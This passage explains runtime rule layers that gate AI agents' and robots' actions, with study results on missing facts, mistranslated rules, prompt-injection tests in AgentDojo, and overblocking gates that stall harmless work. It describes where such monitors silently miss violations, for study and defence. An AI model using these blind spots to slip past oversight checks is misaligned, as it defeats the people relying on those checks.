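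A simple filter that looked for sensitive words and figures in the visible content was right in 96% of the cases it blocked, but caught only 40% of violations. The study's rule layer, Sentinel, did much better because it also had records of who each contact was, what each document was for and who was allowed to have it. Before each outgoing call, Sentinel applies the proposed action to a copy of these records and checks the result against seven rules. It classified 93% of runs correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations.

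The researchers then removed people and documents from Sentinel's records at random and kept the rules the same. They repeated each level of removal 50 times:

| Share of people and documents on record | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

The 100% in the first row comes from the designed test cases, for which the team wrote both the rules and the records. With complete records, Sentinel caught 88% of violations in the models' actual runs. The speed of the decline is therefore more informative than the starting rate. Sentinel can detect the last 20% without the records of people and documents, from where the conversation began.

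Removing records never caused a false alarm. A rule against sending restricted files to outsiders doesn't block a file with no label, so missing facts made the layer more permissive. A log of its vetoes would have contained no mistakes.

In the same study, deleting the most important of the seven rules reduced the share of violations caught by 35 percentage points, while blanking the labels that record how widely each person or document may share information reduced it by 60. The researchers conclude that such a layer is limited mainly by how many of the relevant facts it has, not by how sophisticated its rules are. The evidence comes from one small simulated office with 30 contacts and 40 documents, but the limit follows logically, because no rule can reliably catch a violation if detecting it requires a fact the layer doesn't have.

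### Tests that reach the inputs

An engineer can test the facts in three ways: compare them with labels, change something in the world, or overwrite a fact by hand.

Labels are the most direct test, but she has to sample the 600 doors where no rule fired as well as check the 60 vetoes. The vetoes alone would show her the 15 awake patients but none of the 40 sleeping patients whom the robot disturbed. If she checks 100 of the 600 doors at random and finds seven sleeping patients whom the layer missed, the best estimate for all 600 is 42, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 80. The layer could then have caught between about 36% and 69% of the wrongful entries, so she would need a larger sample.

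The evaluator should label the facts as well as the verdicts, because a system that has learned a shortcut can get every verdict right and still mix up the facts.

To change something in the world, she can ask a volunteer to lie in the bed, then change one thing at a time and check first whether the fact changes and then whether the decision does.

| Change | What the fact should do | What the decision should do |
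|---|---|---|
| The volunteer closes her eyes; a routine meal is due | change to "asleep" | change to "wait" |
| The same, with an isolation sign on the door | change to "asleep" | stay at "wait" |
| The lights go out, but she stays awake | stay at "awake" | stay at "enter" |

In the second row, the robot would wait even if its camera were broken, so checking only the decision would miss the fault. The third row is a control, a change that shouldn't matter. If F outputs "asleep" when the lights go out, it may have learned to recognize darkness rather than sleep, which would explain some of the 15 mistaken vetoes.

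To overwrite a fact, the engineer replaces F's output with a value of her choice and runs the rules again. This helps her find the faulty component. If she replaces the facts at the 55 misread doors with those from the nurse's record and all 55 decisions come out right, the fault lies in F. Sentinel had complete records for the 37 violations it missed, so better facts would not have helped. The paper attributes these misses mainly to gaps in the rules and to model behaviour that the designers hadn't anticipated. In ten of the 37 cases, Sentinel asked the user to confirm instead of blocking the action.

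Overwriting a fact doesn't show whether the fact matches its name. Suppose the extractor that confuses pedestrians with red lights receives an image of a pedestrian. The log gives "red light" as the reason for stopping. If the engineer overwrites "red light" with "no", the car goes, which seems to confirm the log. She would discover the swap only by showing the extractor a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road and noticing that it reports "red light".

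### Predicting which evidence matters

Checking every fact by hand takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with those that could change a decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, trained a language model to identify such facts in written cases. Their method, INTERPACT, deals with rules such as "an applicant qualifies if she is a resident and has a job". Under this rule, a mistake about her residency can reverse the decision only if she has a job.

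To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues adapted contracts and eligibility questions from two existing datasets and marked each condition as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. They then used GPT-5.4 to change one piece of evidence at a time by removing, reversing, weakening or strengthening it, or by replacing it with an alternative or something irrelevant. For each edit, they recorded whether the condition changed and used the rule to work out whether the decision changed too. Paraphrases and added distractions served as controls. This produced 6,913 pairs of cases, before and after an edit.

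During training, the model has to predict how a change in the condition would affect the decision. Suppose the applicant originally qualifies, and an edit weakens the evidence that she is a resident. A separate estimator gives these probabilities for the residency condition after the edit:

| Residency condition | Probability | Decision if she has a job |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.3 | yes |
| Not satisfied | 0.5 | no |
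| Unknown | 0.2 | not enough evidence |

The probability that the decision changes is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If she had no job, the decision would be "no" in every row, so the probability of a change would be 0 however much the residency evidence changed. The model learns the last column from the other facts in the case. Training holds the row for the original condition fixed, because the decision in that row is already known.

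In the main test, the model reads only the original case, with one piece of evidence marked, and answers whether changing that evidence could change the decision. Of the 207 test cases, 85 were critical and 122 were not. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on critical and non-critical cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
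|---|---|---|
| Always "not critical" | 58.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B without special training | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GenRM, the baseline with the highest accuracy | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| INTERPACT | 68.3% | 66.6% |

INTERPACT did better than all six baselines, but it was wrong in nearly a third of the 207 cases. At that sample size, the margin of error on its accuracy is about six points either way, so its 4.5-point lead over GenRM is uncertain. An engineer who used it to decide which facts to check would miss some that mattered.

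The training method seems to matter. Without the fixed row for the original condition, balanced accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to guessing. It fell to 56.9% when the model still learned the decision for each state of the condition but didn't combine those decisions with the probabilities.

The task is much easier when the model can compare the case before and after an edit. On 978 such pairs, with the original condition and decision supplied, INTERPACT detected changed decisions with 90.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 87.7% for GenRM. However, on 381 paraphrases and distractions, INTERPACT wrongly predicted a change 6.3 percentage points more often than GenRM. Zhang and colleagues tested only written evidence and rules that join conditions with "and" or "or".

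Because her rules are explicit, the hospital's engineer can find the critical facts without a model to predict them. She can flip "asleep" in each recorded decision, replay it and see whether the robot's action changes. "Asleep" has no effect where the policy already proposed to wait, or where R2 lets the robot in with urgent medicine, so she can skip it there. At the urgent doors, she should check the sign instead. Where no rule fired and the robot went in with a routine meal, flipping "asleep" would have kept it out, so she should check whether that patient was awake.

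## Rules written by a learned model

So far the hospital's three rules have been correct, and only the facts were in doubt. In many newer systems, a language model translates a policy document into logic, or an algorithm works out rules from past decisions, so the rules become a second learned input. A trace can then prove that the layer applied its formal rule, but not that the rule matches the policy.

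### From a policy sentence to a gate

Suppose the hospital's policy reads: "The robot must not enter while the patient is asleep, except to deliver urgent medicine." Turning this into an enforced rule takes four steps:

1. Find the sentence in the policy document.
2. Write its logic, here as R1 and its exception R2.
3. Match each condition to a fact that the rule layer receives. "Urgent medicine" could be one fact or two, the order's priority and its contents.
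4. Attach the rule to the actions it covers, such as entering and nudging the door open.

*NOMOS* does much the same for agents that call software tools, and uses a language model only to extract the rules. The model must choose each condition from a fixed list that a person prepared. Each rule consists of a condition, the tools it applies to and the original policy sentence. A prohibition blocks a tool while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until its condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition therefore allows the call and a precondition blocks it.

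### One exception, mistranslated three ways

Suppose the robot comes to 100 doors with sleeping patients and no isolation signs, and its policy proposes to enter every time. It is carrying 80 routine orders, 12 orders of urgent medicine and 8 urgent orders of something else, such as clean sheets. The table compares a correct R2 with three mistranslations:

| R2 as the model wrote it | Robot waits at | Decisions against the policy | Log at those doors |
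|---|---|---|---|
| Permit entry if the order is urgent and is medicine (correct) | 88 doors | 0 | not applicable |
| No R2 (missing exception) | 100 doors | 12 waits | R1 fired, and nothing opposed it |
| Permit entry if the order is urgent (wrong scope) | 80 doors | 8 entries | R2 fired and defeated R1 |
| Permit entry if a doctor has confirmed the urgency, a fact that the layer never receives (impossible condition) | 100 doors | 12 waits | R1 fired, and R2's condition failed |

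With the layer off, the robot enters all 100 rooms, whichever version it has. If the engineer judges violations by the layer's own rules, the four versions prevent 88, 100, 80 and 100 violations and allow none. The counts of changed decisions are the same. An engineer who gets 80 or 100 can't tell from that number that the correct one is 88.

Only one of the mistakes leaves a clue in the log. If R2 has the impossible condition, it never fires, even when the robot is carrying urgent medicine, and an engineer might wonder why. If the exception is missing, the log has no R2 entry. If the scope is wrong, the log correctly records that the order was urgent and that R2 defeated R1. As *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, enforcement can't recover a condition that the formal policy leaves out.

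### How often model-written rules are defective

An early measurement came from *AgentSpec* (2025), which introduced a small language for rules that agents must follow. Each rule has a trigger (such as a payment), a condition (such as an amount above a limit) and a response (such as asking the user to confirm). According to *NOMOS*, the AgentSpec rules that a language model wrote for embodied agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By the usual definitions, fewer than one alarm in 20 was false, but the rules missed about 29% of what they should have caught. These figures don't show what was wrong with the rules.

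*NOMOS* sorts the defects by type. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight language model, read the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. It read each policy five times and produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail. A program then checked these against a list of available tools.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
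| Needs information that the guarded tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool in the system can change | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's approval for harmless look-ups | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Repairing the rules, merging duplicates and taking a majority vote left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks may still be needed even with a better translator.

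The last defect in the table would have stopped the shop's agent completely. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. The hospital robot would be stuck in the same way if it had to know whether a patient was asleep before approaching the door, but could only find out by using its camera at the door. An on/off test would find no violations with the layer on, and the log would show the rule firing correctly each time, so the only sign of trouble would be the missing deliveries.

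*NOMOS* tested its checks on a fresh, frozen set of candidate rules, removing the checks one at a time and then all together. Without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With all the checks, every rule could. That perfect result is nearly guaranteed, because the test for whether a rule can function looks for much the same defects as the checks do. The more useful finding is that most of the rules were broken without the checks.

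A broken rule can also have no effect. In a test with an office assistant from the prompt-injection collection AgentDojo, one rule was meant to block emails to unknown people. It looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field is called "recipients", so the rule never fired. Five of the six links between rules and tools in that set failed in the same way. With these rules, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of trials, compared with 7.3% with no gate.

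Repairing such rules can make an agent complete fewer ordinary tasks. In AgentDojo's test with a workplace chat system, one repair cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 trials to none. But the repaired rule was broader than the policy sentence it was based on, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

These checks can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending the request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. The developers found the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay exposed the error because the reversed rule conflicts with a lot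 of good behaviour. Replay would not reveal a missing rule, and it would miss the error in the robot's rule R2, which has the wrong scope, unless the recordings included someone refusing to deliver urgent sheets at night.

### Counting violations with a separate set of rules

To avoid judging the gate by its own rules, the developers of *NOMOS* used a separate checker with hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. It examines every change that the agent made to a customer's records:

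| Policy | Gate | Changes made | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | off | 353 | 234 (66.3%) |
| Airline | on | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
| Retail | off | 611 | 188 (30.8%) |
| Retail | on | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate on, so part of the improvement came from acting less. It still completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% with the gate off, a difference that could be due to chance.

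The developers also audited the checker. They picked 160 changes, deliberately including many violations, and asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge them against the policy clauses that the checker covers. Claude and the checker disagreed on 77. In 30 of these, the records showed that Claude was wrong about the facts. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly over whether a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes. Three were violations that the checker had missed, and one remained unresolved.

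Because of those three misses, the developers added two rules to the checker, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The gate had no rule for either. The violation rate for the shop with the gate on then rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour was the same. A violation rate therefore covers only the clauses that someone has put into the checker, and a breach of a clause missing from both the gate and the checker is counted as compliance.

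### Statutes as programs

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models apply longer and more complicated rules. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model either answers directly or translates the statute and the facts of the case into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run.

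Dou and colleagues selected a hard subset from each area. On the hard tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 had the best result, 44.4%, when it wrote Prolog. With 35 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 60%. On the hard housing questions, the best score was about 47 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on the "yes" and "no" answers. OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, so current models may do better.

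Writing a Prolog program helped the models on some tasks and hurt them on others. On the housing questions, all eight general-purpose models scored higher with Prolog than by answering directly, but on the yes-or-no tax questions, seven of the eight did best without it. Worked examples raised o3's accuracy with Prolog on the baggage-fee task from 18.5% to 90.8%.

Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran normally. A crash warns the user, but a program that runs on a misread statute produces an answer and a valid trace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a similar pattern in other formal languages. Models write valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but no study of open-ended tasks reports a rate of errors in meaning below 10%.

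Checking only a program's answer isn't enough either. Dou and colleagues released a reference program for every task, and kept a program if it ran and gave the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a program that misstates the law can easily pass this test, much as a network can reach the right action by a reasoning shortcut.

### Changing the logic itself

Even when a model translates the rules faithfully, the same policy and facts can lead to different decisions depending on the logic the model writes them in. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that obliges the robot to enter with urgent medicine, and its gate opens only if the rules explicitly permit entry. In KD, a standard logic of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so the gate opens. Ordinary first-order logic doesn't include this principle, so unless someone adds it as a rule, the prover can't derive the permission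 and the robot waits.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares four logics on the same 103 short arguments, many of them from medical ethics. In one argument, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to give it. A language model translates each argument into the chosen logic, and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

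GPT-4o with the logic KD had the highest success rate, 77.67%. Both models in the study struggled with first-order logic, though it did best on commonsense arguments and led to fewer syntax errors. The other logics did better on ethics and on arguments about exceptions.

The experiment shows that the logic affects what the model adds to the argument. For the feverish patient, the first-order version added an exception about mental competence to the principle of respecting autonomy. The KD version added a statement that the doctor ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer holds. The experiment doesn't measure how often a change of logic reverses a verdict, because the conclusion to be proved is the same in every run.

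Letting a model add premises until the proof succeeds is useful for filling gaps in an explanation but risky for a rule layer. The proof then shows what someone would have to assume to reach the conclusion, and the hospital's policy might not contain that assumption.

### Rules learned from cases

Sometimes there is no written policy, only a record of decisions. In his thesis, Alcaraz developed an algorithm called ARIA to find the reasons that make a norm apply or not, so that engineers don't have to write every exception by hand. ARIA treats each possible fact, such as "safety is high", as an argument. It starts with a graph that contains only the decision to be explained, then adds attacks between arguments one at a time. It searches for the graph with the fewest mistakes on the examples, and if two graphs tie, it chooses the one with fewer attacks.

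Across six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy on examples it had not trained on, and two variants averaged 91.1% and 91.4%. A common statistical classifier averaged about 89.5% because of one poor result on heart disease. On the other five datasets it beat ARIA by about 96% to 94%. The data covered subjects such as congressional votes, thyroid disease and wine, so these averages don't show how well ARIA learns norms.

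Alcaraz also tried 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA and the variant that lets arguments support each other both scored 98.4% on the same test data, but they learned different rules. In one example, both chose to spare two people who were crossing legally rather than five who were not. ARIA's explanation included the legal crossing and the fact that the number of children was the same either way. The variant's explanation included only the legal crossing, and nothing in its graph could override that reason. Each explanation correctly describes the rules that model learned, but high accuracy doesn't show which is closer to people's actual reasons.

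The hospital robot's R2 could go wrong in the same way if ARIA learned from nurses' records in which every urgent order happened to be for medicine. "Urgent" and "urgent medicine" would then fit the records equally well, and the preference for smaller graphs would favour "urgent". The robot would end up with the same wrong-scope exception that the language model wrote.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) collects dilemmas through a dialogue with ethicists, along with the ethically relevant features of each dilemma and the right action. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits every example, to find a principle for preferring one action over another. One application was a small humanoid robot in eldercare.

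Anderson and Anderson checked the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which ethicists agreed with the system's judgements on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is better evidence than a good fit to the training cases, because the method ensures that fit. However, according to a later account of *GenEth*, the program learns from cases where ethicists already agree on the relevant features and on what to do. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles dilemmas on which ethicists disagree. It also takes the features as given, so it can't show whether a robot would recognize them in a patient's room.

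### What checking by people adds

A person who knows the policy can notice that a rule is missing, which no log can show. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends two checks before a rule set goes into use. Checking that every requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule would catch a missing R2. Checking that the source text justifies each formal rule should catch an R2 that covers sheets.

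Formal rules are hard to read, so some systems translate them back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this with a language model on 650 planted errors, such as the wrong person or a permission turned into a prohibition, and found 94.6% of them. When the researchers checked 1,148 rules that their system had written, the method missed five errors, three of them in rules that had lost a condition. None of the planted errors was a lost condition, so the 94.6% is weak evidence of how well the method would catch "urgent medicine" being reduced to "urgent".

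People miss such errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to have a language model translate legal statements into code. Three of the translations contained errors that the researchers didn't notice until they were writing the paper, and they had already accepted one of those translations as correct. One left out the time period that the law covered. Another used a distance function that ignores altitude, so it would treat a satellite as zero distance from the ground directly below it. Noticing the errors was harder than fixing them, since the model usually corrected an error within two or three rounds once someone pointed it out.

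Rules written by people can contain the same mistake as the model's. Under the airline policy in *NOMOS*, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but a separate clause allows these passengers to change cabin. The model's rule blocked both kinds of change, and so did the hand-written rule in the checker. When the developers compared the two rule sets on recorded conversations, the checker marked all 228 of the gate's airline refusals as correct, including refusals of cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. The mistake became clear when Claude compared the refusals with the full policy and the developers reread the clause on cabins.

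A nurse could test R2 without reading any logic. Using only the policy sentence, she would write down what the robot should do when it brings a sleeping patient urgent medicine, and when it brings urgent sheets. The medicine case exposes both the missing exception and the impossible condition, and the sheets case exposes the wrong scope. However, her answers depend on how she reads the policy. If she and her colleagues disagree about whether a late dose of a routine painkiller counts as urgent, the hospital has to decide that before anyone can say whether the rule is right.
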